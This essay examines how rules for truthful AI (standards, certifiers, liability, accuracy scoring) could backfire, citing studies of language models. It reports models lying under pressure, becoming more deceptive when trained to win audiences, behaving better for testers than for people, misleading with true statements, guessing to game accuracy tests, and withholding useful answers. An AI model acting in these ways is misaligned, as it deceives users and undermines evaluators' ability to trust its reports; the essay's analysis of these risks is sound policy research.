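# Rules for truthful AI: which could backfire, and how to judge their effects in advance

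## What truthfulness means for AI and how a rule can affect it

Language models are computer programs that write text in response to requests. People use them to look up medical facts, draft contracts, follow the news and decide what to buy, but some of what the models write is false. Governments, courts and researchers have responded with many kinds of rules, including tests before release, lawsuits, warning labels and conditions in government contracts. Each is a regulatory lever, a tool that a government, court or standards body can use to change how companies build AI systems or how people use them.

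A rule's direct effect is the change in the falsehoods it targets. Its indirect effects are any other changes it causes through the behaviour of developers, users, competitors or officials. For example, a company that fears a lawsuit over a wrong answer about medicines can make its system more accurate, or it can stop the system from answering such questions. A rule is counterproductive if, on balance, it leaves people worse informed than they would have been without it. Such rules are hard to spot in advance because the damage seldom shows up in the figure officials track.

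### Why language models state falsehoods

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in a vast collection of human writing, so the model imitates what people write, including their errors. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a long paper on how society might govern AI falsehoods, gives examples from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Asked for the closest supermarket, it gave the corner of Main Street and Elm Street, a plausible address somewhere in the United States but the wrong answer for the researchers, who were in Oxford. The training text also doesn't show a model when to write "I don't know", because the people who wrote it were ignorant of different things.

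Developers then train the model further on human reactions. The model generates several texts, people rate them (or a computer records which headline people clicked), and the developer adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. This improves accuracy if the raters catch falsehoods, but they often don't, because checking a claim takes longer than noticing that it is witty. Many ordinary accuracy tests also reward guessing over leaving an answer blank.

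The supermarket example is a hallucination, a fluent but false or invented statement that nobody aimed for. Training on people's reactions can instead produce falsehoods that survive because they benefit someone. Evans and colleagues call this an AI "lie", which they define as a false statement that some process has strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. The definition doesn't require intention, so a statement may count as a lie even if the system's owner only asked for more clicks.

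In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this on two small models, Qwen and Llama. The models wrote competing sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Twenty simulated people, played by another model, chose between the versions, and the researchers trained each writer on the winners. They then had a stronger model check the texts against the original facts. After one form of this training, Llama's pitches beat those of its untrained version about 56 percent of the time, and the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent. The share of Qwen's social media posts with disinformation rose more, from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. The problem appeared even when the models had instructions to stay truthful.

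Falsehoods rose in five of the six combinations of model and setting. The exception was Llama on social media, where disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent. One training method raised misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches by more than half, from 0.91 to 1.43 percent, but won practically no extra sales, so it is hard to argue that those falsehoods survived because they sold. The audience was simulated, but real people also preferred the trained Llama pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons, so a seller would have a reason to train this way.

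Regulators should expect attempts to evade a rule against falsehoods that bring in sales, because somebody profits from them. Hallucinations, by contrast, usually embarrass the company whose system produced them, so the company has its own motive to get rid of them.

### Truthfulness and honesty

A system is truthful if what it states is true, and honest if what it states matches what it believes. Suppose a system misreads a camera image of a plane and takes the plane for a bird. If it answers "It's a bird", the answer is honest but untruthful. If it had recognized the plane but answered "It's a bird" because the user was hoping for one, the answer would be neither honest nor truthful.

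Evans and colleagues put the two properties as conditions on every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.

A system that never states anything meets both conditions perfectly, which is one reason why a rule about falsehood needs watching.

An honesty rule requires a way to find out what a machine "believes". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that researchers can sometimes establish what a system assesses as true by examining its internal workings. Where they can't, honesty has no operational definition. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) instead inferred a model's beliefs from its behaviour. They asked the model about a fact several times in a neutral way and took a consistent answer as its belief. Then they put the model under pressure,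 for instance by requesting a press statement that would read better with the fact changed, and counted a lie whenever the statement contradicted the belief.

The ten models in the paper's main table, all from early 2025 or before, lied in between 26.6 and 63.0 percent of the examples. A more lasting result is that across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). An official who tracks only accuracy could therefore see scores rise with each generation of models without learning whether the models state things they "know" to be false.

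Evans and colleagues would still build rules on truthfulness, because an outsider can check a statement against the world without examining the system's internals. They also point to a loophole in honesty rules, which they call strategic delusion. If false statements are profitable but dishonest ones are penalised, the profitable system is one that sincerely believes the falsehoods it states. Since no system is always right, they would penalise only negligent falsehoods, those that an AI system of its time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. The drawback of basing rules on truthfulness is that somebody has to decide what is true.

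### The question of counterproductive rules

Owen Cotton-Barratt, Owain Evans and their co-authors took questions about the paper on October 26 and 27 in an online "ask me anything" session, *AMA on Truthful AI* (2021). One reader recalled that a few years earlier, people had often said government should stay out of AI because nobody knew enough about which interventions would be counterproductive. The reader asked whether that had changed and what the obvious things to look at were.

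The first reply accepted much of the premise. Its writer had no regulation to recommend yet and thought people first needed more groundwork on building and recognising truthful systems. But the writer also thought regulation would probably come eventually, and that it would be better if based on a deep understanding of the possible levers and "their direct and indirect effects". A second reply pointed out that the European Union was already drafting its AI Act. The draft would have banned certain subliminal techniques and required providers to tell people when they were dealing with a machine. The second writer also knew of no concrete rule worth pushing for, but would have been surprised if the right answer was to oppose them all.

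AI regulation has come, as predicted. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count over 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. Only some of these bills concern falsehood.

Another participant in the session asked whether, assuming regulation was coming anyway, the kind inspired by *Truthful AI* would be better or worse than the default. This participant found it plausibly better but "mostly it seems not that different", and asked what the default rules would look like and why they would be significantly worse. The underlying worry was that politicians and chief executives might take up the paper's ideas and end up increasing the pressure on AI systems to believe or state falsehoods, just as the public came to trust those systems more.

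One of the paper's authors replied to that worry that the burden of proof lies with anyone who would leave a problem unfixed for fear of complacency. The author added that the paper was mainly for researchers, whose later work could inform politicians when they sought advice. The second point is reasonable, but the first helps little, because assigning the burden of proof settles who has to argue and leaves the size of the effects unknown. Comparing a rule with the default, which may itself be another rule, requires at least a rough idea of how large those effects are.

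### The levers

Curl and Rozenshtein sort AI laws by the harm they address, how they work, and whom they target, from chip makers to end users. Their first design choice is whether to prevent a harm or respond to it. Rules on AI falsehoods also differ in this respect.

| Lever | Who applies it | At what point |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness standards | Certifiers and adjudicators, public or private | Before release, and again when someone challenges a statement |
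| Scoring | Researchers and companies that run tests | During development, when developers compare versions of a model |
| Liability | Courts, when an injured person or company sues | After a false statement has done harm |
| Labels | Lawmakers, through duties on developers and platforms | When the output reaches a reader |
| Content mandates | Government regulators | Before a service opens and while it runs |
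| Purchasing rules | Government agencies as customers | When an agency awards a contract, and during its term |
| Consumer protection | Consumer-protection agencies | After a company has put a product or a claim about it on the market |

The last column is a little misleading, because a lever can change behaviour before it is applied. A developer who expects to be in court next year will alter the system now. Whatever the timing, someone must decide what counts as false. Curl and Rozenshtein put the difficulty of doing this objectively, consistently and apolitically first among the obstacles to regulating misinformation.

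### Six indirect channels

The test for each case that follows is the rule's direct effect together with six channels through which it can help or harm indirectly.

Withholding means refusing or failing to give an answer that would have been true and useful. For example, a parent asks at midnight for the dose of a common fever medicine, and the system recommends seeing a doctor, although the dose is on the box. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that excessive restrictions could make models too cautious to serve as teaching tools or research assistants. Counting false statements does not measure this loss, and may even make it look like an improvement.

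Some rules lead to substitution, where deception shifts to forms that the rule doesn't cover, such as misleading true statements, instead of decreasing. A used-car dealer who is forbidden to lie about a car's history can still say that it has had "only one previous owner" and omit that the owner was a rental company. Evans and colleagues knowingly leave this gap open. They would like AI systems to avoid misleading truths as well, but consider that standard too vague to enforce. They suggest that users ask a truthful system whether a trusted third party would judge its earlier statement misleading, though this works only for users who think to ask.

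The third channel is changed trust. A traveller who used to check train times against the official timetable may stop once the travel assistant is certified, and then miss the last train because the assistant gave the wrong time. More trust can lead users to act on more false answers but also on more true ones, as some invented numbers show. If 10 of every 100 answers are false and users act on 20 percent of answers without checking, they act on 2 false answers and 18 true ones. If a rule then cuts the false answers to 4, and reassured users act on 60 percent, they act on 2.4 false answers and 57.6 true ones. Assuming that an answer nobody acts on does neither good nor harm, the rule is counterproductive only if acting on a false answer does more than 99 times as much harm as acting on a true one does good. That is hard to imagine for restaurant tips, but perhaps not for drug doses. Trust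 can also fall too far, as when widespread talk of fakes lets people dismiss authentic material.

A rule can also burden firms unequally. An allergen test that costs the same for every product is a minor expense for a supermarket chain but a serious one for a village bakery. Evans and colleagues add that established companies may lobby to keep such barriers high. They are more worried about rules that are expensive to follow but easy to evade, since these put conscientious firms at a disadvantage. The burden also varies with subject matter. A car maker can easily verify a claim about average fuel consumption, but a public health agency would have found it much harder to verify in mid-2020 that COVID-19 was airborne.

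Capture happens when a political or commercial interest takes control of the body that judges truth. For example, the largest hotel in a resort could buy the website where guests rate hotels, and guests might not notice that the ratings were no longer independent. Evans and colleagues most fear that a government would appoint sympathetic judges of truth and use them to censor while appearing to protect the truth. They suggest having several such bodies, but concede that this also creates more chances for someone to capture one.

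Finally, early rules and rulings can shape later ones through precedent. A truth-judging body could repeat an early mistake by citing its own past decisions, or by relying on AI judges that it approved because they agreed with those decisions, much as clinics might copy a mistaken penicillin allergy from a child's file for thirty years. Evans and colleagues think the core of the first standards could last for decades, which gives them a reason to start early. A cautious legislator might therefore put an expiry date on the first attempt.

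## Proposals for a legal truthfulness standard with certifiers and adjudicators

Besides saying which falsehoods a society should penalise, Evans and colleagues sketched institutions for penalising them. A certifier would test AI systems before release, an adjudicator would judge statements afterwards, and whoever was at fault would face sanctions. They offered the sketch as a starting point and expected experience to overturn parts of it. It is concrete enough to apply to a case and to criticise, as several readers have done.

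### What the standard forbids

Laws against human falsehoods often require proof of an intention to deceive, proof of harm, or both, and neither requirement suits software. A sales system that learned from what customers bought may have no identifiable intention, and its owner can plausibly deny wanting it to lie. Harm is expensive to prove because someone has to trace events long after the conversation, and some victims never learn that they were harmed. Suppose an insurer's chatbot tells a patient that the policy doesn't cover an expensive treatment when it does. The patient goes without the treatment and doesn't know there is anything to complain about, but anyone who compares the chatbot's statement with the policy can quickly spot the error.

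Evans and colleagues therefore propose judging the statement itself, in two steps. Evaluators first ask whether the statement is unacceptably likely to be false, using everything known at the time of the evaluation, including facts that emerged after the statement was made. They then ask whether an AI system of the time could have recognised this from the information it had or should have been given by its owner. For example, a system that repeats outdated opening hours from a shop's own website is wrong but not negligent.

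What counts as "unacceptably likely" to be false depends on the subject and on how confidently the statement is worded. Informed people disagree about whether minimum wages reduce employment, so evaluators would penalise a flat answer either way but accept a tentative one. The standard almost always permits silence, so a system could comply while withholding information. The proposal relies on customers to avoid systems that hedge too much.

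Sanctions would rise steeply with the severity of the falsehood. One proposed way to rate a whole system is to give each claim an accuracy score between 0 and 1 and count its falsehood as (1 − accuracy)^a, where a larger a puts more weight on the worst claims. With a = 1, ten nearly accurate claims scoring 0.9 each count as much in total as one outright falsehood scoring 0. With a = 3, the ten claims together count a hundredth as much as the outright falsehood.

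### A disputed claim about a hat

In one of the paper's examples, an AI system sells hats and falsely claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light. The hats block only UVB, which causes most sunburn, while most of the ultraviolet light that reaches the ground is UVA. The software company that built the system is the developer, and the customer is the user. The hat shop is the "principal", the party that decides where to use the system and what it should aim for. In other cases one organisation may fill several of these roles.

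Before release, a certifier tests the system. If the system states a negligent falsehood once in every 1,000 exchanges, the certifier needs thousands of test conversations to estimate that rate, so software has to conduct most of them. The system might then behave well with automated testers and worse with people. A developer could arrange this on purpose, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars that ran cleanly only during emissions tests. The certifier can also search for the worst thing the system will say. Almost any system fails on some strange input, so for this search Evans and colleagues suggest requiring only that a system never lie to cover up an earlier mistake. The hat seller, for example, should stop defending its claim when asked follow-up questions about UVA.

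Suppose the system passes and a customer later challenges the claim. The adjudicator first determines what the statement meant to the people who heard it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 percent of customers take "almost all ultraviolet light" literally and 20 percent take it to mean the rays that burn. If experts rate the accuracy of the literal reading at 0.05 and the loose reading at 0.95, the statement scores 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.23.

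A panel of benchmark AI systems with limited computing resources then scores the same statement to establish whether an AI could have detected a falsehood. If these systems give the literal reading 0.2 and the other reading 0.9, their combined score is 0.34. This score and the earlier one are both below the threshold of 0.4, so the claim is negligent. But if a misleading data sheet from the manufacturer had led the benchmark systems to give the literal reading 0.6, their combined score would be 0.66, and the claim would be false but not negligent.

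A simpler test of negligence is to ask other shops' sales systems about the same hats. The hat seller was negligent if nearly all of them give more accurate answers, counting "I don't know" as more accurate than a false claim. This test fails when every system in a trade has learned the same profitable falsehood. That could well happen, since El and Zou's sales models became less truthful after the researchers trained them to win customers.

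The adjudicator still has to decide who, if anyone, is liable. The shop is liable if it told the system to promise sun protection whatever the facts, and the developer is liable if it built a system with too little regard for truth. Neither is liable if both had good reason to trust the manufacturer's data sheet. Few complaints would get a full inquiry. Inexpensive software would predict what one would find, and a panel would take only the uncertain cases.

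These proposals depend on evaluators understanding a subject at least as well as the system they are judging. Evans and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a group of experts outperformed AI on almost any question, but that is no longer true in every field. An adjudicator who can't follow a claim must either penalise it, which deprives users of the system's knowledge, or let it pass, which gives the system room to lie. Evans and colleagues suggest having trusted AI systems help judge untrusted ones, but someone would first have to establish which systems deserve the trust.

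### What the institutions need

Certification and adjudication can work separately or together. They have different blind spots, and Evans and colleagues list different requirements for each.

| | Certifier | Adjudicator |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Full access to the system before release | Records of statements and their context |
| Technique | A way to measure the truthfulness of a whole system | A fast way to judge large numbers of statements |
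| Surroundings | A market that treats certified and uncertified systems differently | Frequent challenges, and the power to punish |
| Institution | Assurance that the released system is the one it tested | Means of gathering local evidence |
| Main dangers | Blocking new designs that it can't assess; demanding "brainwashed" systems | Stifling original ideas; censoring claim by claim after capture |

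Some of these requirements have drawbacks of their own. Adjudicators can judge only recorded statements, so the proposal calls for storing conversations, including those in which people ask about their health or marriage. Certifiers face a technical problem, because the proposal identifies no general way for a user to verify which software a distant company's computers are running. It relies instead on occasional audits, with severe consequences for a company that swaps the certified system for another. It also suggests a third kind of body, similar to existing consumer-protection groups, that would try to provoke falsehoods from released systems and publish the results.

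Certification could be optional, with developers applying for a certificate to show customers. This would work only to the extent that customers cared about certification. A mandatory standard would instead cover every system in some domain, such as an app store, travel sales or a whole country, with licensed exceptions for purposes such as research. People could then rely on any system in that domain without checking for a certificate. Evans and colleagues see greater benefits in broader domains, but also a greater risk of harmful overregulation. They also expected enforcement to be easier while a few companies controlled all the capable systems. Now that anyone can download a capable model, a national law doesn't reach many of the people who run one, so gatekeepers such as app stores matter more.

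The standard would tighten over time. A lenient standard at first would keep useful systems affordable, and crude falsehoods are easy to spot even without a strict one. As the benchmark systems improve, more statements would count as negligent without any change to the rule, and regulators could also raise the threshold. Where falsehoods are especially dangerous, the proposal includes a minimum standard from the beginning, even if no existing system could meet it. The automatic tightening could make a small business with a two-year-old system negligent even though it had changed nothing, while a company that renews its models every few months would barely be affected.

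### The foreseen harms and the remedies

Evans and colleagues foresee risks of capture, early mistakes becoming entrenched, and costs that fall hardest on honest firms. They also foresee that control over what AI systems state could spread to what people say, for instance if everyone had to have an AI assistant vouch for their words. It could also spread to what AI systems "think", which is presumably what the word "brainwashed" refers to.

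The proposals' main protection against censorship is to allow dissent with a caveat. A system could state that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it added that almost every scientist disagrees. If a regime bans an opinion even with caveats, that is a warning sign of censorship that outsiders can test for. Caveats are less reliable at keeping readers well informed, because people skip them or use software that drops them when shortening a text. Professing ignorance can also mislead when the source is knowledgeable. If a system confidently answers every other chemistry question but writes that it has no idea whether a common sweetener is safe, readers will start to suspect the sweetener.

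To keep mistaken rulings from becoming entrenched, the proposal would have adjudicators decide on evidence without being bound by precedent. Many rulings would be provisional, and a developer could recover a penalty if the penalised statement turned out to be true. This is sensible, but it makes the law harder to predict, and developers need to predict it. Past rulings will be the best available data on what the adjudicator accepts, so developers will train their models on them. A mistaken ruling could then keep influencing what the models say long after the adjudicator has withdrawn it.

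The proposal that drew the most criticism was to spread the judging over several bodies, or over decentralised ones modelled on Wikipedia or on prediction markets, where people bet on the answer to a question and the odds serve as a forecast. A body with thousands of scattered contributors is hard to capture by appointing a few allies. But one reader pointed out in an online discussion that Wikipedia and academia are also decentralised, and both face widespread complaints of left-wing bias. Prediction markets and open-source software work well because errors show up quickly, as when a program fails to run. There is no such test for questions like why two social groups have different outcomes, and the reader thought we know very little about how to protect any body that judges them from capture.

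In reply, the authors accepted part of this and added that capture is a matter of degree. Most questions people ask, such as whether a doctor is an expert in the right sub-field, have no political side. The reader answered that a system trained to satisfy even a mildly biased judge is no longer being trained for truth, and that the bias could appear in unpredictable places. Researchers could test this by training a model against a slightly biased judge and looking for bias in its answers on unrelated subjects. Another reader feared that each large political camp would set up its own certifier, and that people would pick the AI system whose certifier shared their views. The authors suggested making standards optional, but this doesn't prevent the problem, because people would be dividing themselves by choice.

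Evans and colleagues want the expected sanction to exceed the cost of compliance so that honest firms don't lose out. If compliance costs $2 million and a cheat has a 5 percent chance of getting caught, the fine must exceed $40 million, more than many small firms could pay. Another critic raised a deeper problem. If the fine depends on how false a statement is, a careless slip that earned nothing draws the same fine as a calculated lie that earned millions. Fines large enough to deter the lie would ruin firms over slips, but if regulators lowered them to tolerate slips, liars could treat them as an ordinary business expense. A regulator could solve this by measuring the gain or the harm, but the proposal judges statements in order to avoid that measurement.

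A final proposal is for governments to set the required results and license private regulators to enforce them, so that competition keeps costs down. However, firms may choose the most lenient regulator. There is a precedent in the "trust seals" that many websites bought from private issuers to reassure visitors. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) compared such sites with data on website safety. It found that sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Edelman attributed this to lax checking, which made the seal most attractive to untrustworthy sites. The comparison doesn't show that seals made any site behave worse, but visitors who took the seal as a good sign were mistaken. A mandatory truthfulness standard would avoid this selection because every system would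 have to be assessed, but an optional one would need tests that untruthful systems fail.

### Certified systems that mislead with true statements

Even a strict certifier would leave a gap if it tested only for falsehoods. One critic of the proposal expected such a standard to do more harm than good in the near term, mainly because of the trust that certification is supposed to create.

If a system earns more when it misleads people, a rule that removes its false statements leaves that incentive in place. Training will then favour whatever still works, such as selective facts, suggestive stories and emotional pressure. The critic compared this to a chess program that may not give checkmate with its queen but still beats an amateur just as often in other ways. The certificate also encourages people to relax and put more trust in the kinds of statement that now mislead them. The certified hat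 seller can no longer claim protection from almost all ultraviolet light, but it can mention that dermatologists recommend hats and that this one blocks UVB.

Deception can also be spread across several systems. For example, one system might correctly tell an investor that a company has opened a new factory, and another might correctly report that two rivals doubled their profits after opening similar ones. The investor then concludes that the company's profits are about to double. Because no system stated this, no adjudicator can penalise anyone for it.

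Evans and colleagues recommend that users ask follow-up questions. This is a partial answer, because a false reply would itself count as a negligent falsehood. The critic accepted that even a low rate of detection might be enough if penalties were high. But a system needs detailed information about a user to avoid misleading that particular person, and it can use the same information to predict when the person won't ask. Having specialists put these questions to the system during certification seems more promising.

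The critic also recognised a limit to this argument. If subtle methods work better than lies, profit-seeking systems will use them with or without a standard, so the standard does no damage. It backfires only where lying is quicker, because without the standard people would meet many lies and stay on their guard. The critic said this was possible but did not claim it was probable. The effect also depends on how capable the systems are, since a system that is bad at manipulation may have few other ways to mislead people if it can't lie. The practical advice was to call certified systems "credible" instead of "truthful", and to use harmless demonstrations to show users how these systems can still mislead them.

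### Evidence from vaccine posts

The best figures on how much harm true but misleading statements do, compared with false ones, come from posts by people and news organisations on Facebook during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) combined experiments on 18,725 participants with crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to estimate how each of 13,206 links about vaccines changed people's intention to get vaccinated. They then multiplied each link's effect by the number of times people had seen it.

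Facebook links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation were more persuasive to those who saw them than unflagged links, but few people saw them. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, a report from an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, says that flagged links lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user. Unflagged links that encouraged doubt about vaccines lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* illustrates the contrast with a false post about tracking microchips in the vaccine and a factual article about a healthy young person who died after receiving it. MIT Sloan (2024) reported that much of the damaging material came from mainstream news outlets, including a Chicago Tribune story about a doctor's death. In an exploratory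 calculation, the researchers estimated that without the sceptical content, up to 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated.

As a rough guide, these numbers imply that a narrow standard which removed every flagged falsehood, with no side effects, would have prevented about 2 percent of the estimated damage (0.05 of 2.33 points). That benefit would have vanished if the standard had also made the unflagged material 2.2 percent more influential, for example because readers trusted it more.

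This evidence has limits. Unflagged links weren't necessarily true, since fact-checkers never looked at most links. Facebook showed flagged posts to fewer people, so part of the gap may reflect the success of a rule against falsehoods. The researchers also estimated effects on intentions, not on actual vaccinations. And the study supports only part of the critic's argument. Misleading truths did more total damage than flagged falsehoods because far more people saw them, but each view did less. Nothing in the study suggests that credibility made an individual post more persuasive. For AI, then, reach may be the main thing to watch. If app stores and employers admit only certified systems, a certified system that misleads subtly will have a very large audience.

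### A legal duty to reduce careless speech

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, propose a rule that would cover such material. It applies to answers to factual questions when an ordinary user would take the answer as authoritative. Such an answer is "careless speech" if it contains errors, relies on a single school of thought, omits context that readers need, gives no sign of uncertainty, or has missing, invented or badly summarised references. A true answer can therefore be careless, as when a customer asks about sun protection and a hat seller replies only that the hat blocks UVB. The reply passes a test for negligent falsehoods but fails this one, because it leaves out UVA, which the customer also needs to know about.

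The two proposals also differ about which errors matter most. Evans and colleagues would begin with severe falsehoods that any well-informed person would recognise, because the case for penalising those is strongest. Wachter and colleagues worry less about obvious hallucinations than about subtle inaccuracies and one-sided answers in a confident tone, which can convince even experts. They expect the damage to build up slowly in science, education and shared knowledge. The vaccine figures support this focus, at least for material with a large audience.

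They found little in European law that would require a language model to be truthful. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and, for the largest models, to assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not require the models' output to be true. The revised Product Liability Directive compensates people for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, none of which results from a slightly inaccurate history lesson. The proposed AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission has since withdrawn, would have required proof of concrete harm to an individual. The Digital Services Act regulates platforms that carry other people's content, while a language model produces its own.

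Perhaps the most useful precedent is a German case from 2013. The chairman of a food supplement company had sued Google because its search box completed his name with "fraud" and "Scientology", neither of which had any basis in fact. The Federal Court of Justice knew that the suggestions reflected what other people had typed, but it still held that users expect a real connection between a name and the suggested words, and that Google was responsible for the suggestions. Google had to act only after someone alerted it to a violation, but it then had to prevent similar ones. The man won partly because the suggestions damaged his reputation, and careless speech seldom does that.

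Wachter and colleagues therefore want a new legal duty requiring providers of language models to bring their models closer to established fact, draw on a representative range of sources, report publicly on how they do this, and consult the people affected when a subject is especially contentious. They insist that no single entity, public or private, should be the sole arbiter of truth. Evans and colleagues would have an adjudicator rule on individual statements, whereas this duty would concern how the provider built the system. That makes it harder for a government to censor one claim at a time, but it also makes a breach harder to prove. Wachter and colleagues accept that observers can reasonably disagree about whether a given answer is careless.

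Two side effects are easy to foresee. A provider that must show a diversity of sources may give fringe views more room than the evidence deserves, as broadcasters have done by pairing climate scientists with sceptics. Providers may also have their models refuse more questions. Wachter and colleagues warn that existing safety restrictions can stop models from discussing historical violence against ethnic groups, in effect erasing it from the record. Yet a flat refusal makes no factual claim, so it seems to fall outside their definition of careless speech.

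## Accuracy scores that reward guessing or refusing

The certifier that Evans and colleagues propose would have to turn thousands of a system's answers into a score. Regulators already ask for something similar, which they call accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) lists data-protection bodies in Britain, Belgium, Sweden and the EU whose guidance on AI makes accuracy central. The word can mean the share of all questions that a system answers correctly, the share of its answers that are correct, or just a small number of falsehoods. Developers choose and train models to do well on whatever is measured, so the definition affects what a system does when it probably doesn't have the answer.

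### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and his co-authors, most of whom worked at OpenAI, trace such errors to two stages of development. In the first, a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can reproduce only those that appeared in its training text. The researchers prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many others are missing from the text.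 Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because every capital appears many times.

Later training could teach the model to write "I don't know", but the tests developers compete on discourage this. Most of them give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while admitting ignorance has none, so guessing is always the better policy. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale. Graders are told to give 5 or 6 points to a fair answer with factual errors, but only 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help the user. They might well put "I don't know" in the lower group.

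*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up published in Nature, compares two small OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, and declined 63.2 percent. Ranking the models by the share of questions answered correctly puts o4-mini first, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers.

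The researchers then told both models that only correct answers would count and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini now answered nearly every question and got 21.8 percent right, compared with 20.2 percent for the other model. Its right answers had risen by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9, so its earlier caution had prevented about ten wrong answers for every right answer it missed.

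### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence is above *t*, a threshold between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

Suppose the model's chance of being right is *p*. If it answers, its expected score is

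*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. A threshold of 0 carries no penalty, which makes it the same as ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

Some school exams have used such penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the model should see the penalty, so that it can guess in one setting and hold back in another. They also want the penalty in mainstream tests, because a developer who does well on the existing specialized hallucination tests may still lose ground on the popular rankings.

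An example with invented numbers shows how much the scoring matters. A model faces 1,000 questions. It has a 95 percent chance of being right on each of 600 questions, a 60 percent chance on each of 250 and a 20 percent chance on each of the remaining 150. The table gives the expected results of four policies.

| Policy | Right | False | Withheld | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 9 |
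|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 750 | 250 | 0 | 500 | −1,500 |
| Answer if over 50% likely to be right | 720 | 130 | 150 | 590 | −450 |
| Answer if over 90% likely to be right | 570 | 30 | 400 | 540 | 300 |
| Answer nothing | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a law requires systems to answer at least 75 percent of all questions correctly. Only the first policy passes, and it produces the most falsehoods. A developer whose model declines the hardest 150 questions would have to make it guess, which would add 30 right answers and 120 false ones.

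If the law instead allows at most 30 falsehoods per 1,000 questions, the model has to withhold its 400 least reliable answers, 180 of which would have been right. If the legislature later lowers the limit to 10, the model can answer only 200 of the remaining 600 questions, which removes 20 more falsehoods but also 380 more right answers. A rule that sets a minimum percentage of correct answers among those given has a similar fault, since a system can reach 100 percent by answering only questions it can't get wrong.

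Each policy in the table produces fewer falsehoods than the one above it but also fewer right answers, and the tradeoff gets worse further down. Moving from the first policy to the second avoids 120 falsehoods and loses 30 right answers. Moving from the second to the third avoids 100 falsehoods and loses 150 right answers. Whether that second move is worthwhile depends on how much harm a falsehood does compared with the good a right answer does.

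The threshold expresses that comparison, so somebody has to choose it. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym is less serious than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. They consider it impractical to match the penalty to the real harm in every case, but argue that graders can still be objective if they state the threshold, even an arbitrary one. An arbitrary threshold is good enough for comparing models but riskier in a law, because a single strict threshold could make an assistant as hesitant about restaurants as about drug doses. The scoring also treats all errors as equally bad and has no way to score a hedged answer such as "probably in autumn".

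The method also works only if the model's confidence is roughly accurate. If the model in the example were 95 percent confident on the questions it gets right 60 percent of the time, it would answer them even at a threshold of 0.9. It would then state 130 falsehoods instead of 30 and score −450.

### How models do when errors cost points

Overconfidence of this kind was common early in 2026. For the Nature paper, researchers tested four leading models of the time on SimpleQA and told them the penalty for each error. The models mostly declined more questions as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so a program that always wrote "I don't know" would have scored higher.

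The researchers also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers each question twice and declines if it judges that its two answers disagree. The published scores imply that this cut wrong answers from 28 to 9 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and from 44 to 14 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5. But correct answers also fell, from 71 to 61 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49 to 42 percent for GPT-5. A developer who looked only at the share of correct answers would have rejected a safeguard that removed about two thirds of the wrong ones. When scoring subtracted one point for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised the scores of all four models.

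It also raised them at every other penalty, including zero, when the question stated the scoring. At zero, however, the researchers used a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never declined. That may be a good way to find right answers, but it doesn't show that a more cautious model can keep its place in an ordinary ranking.

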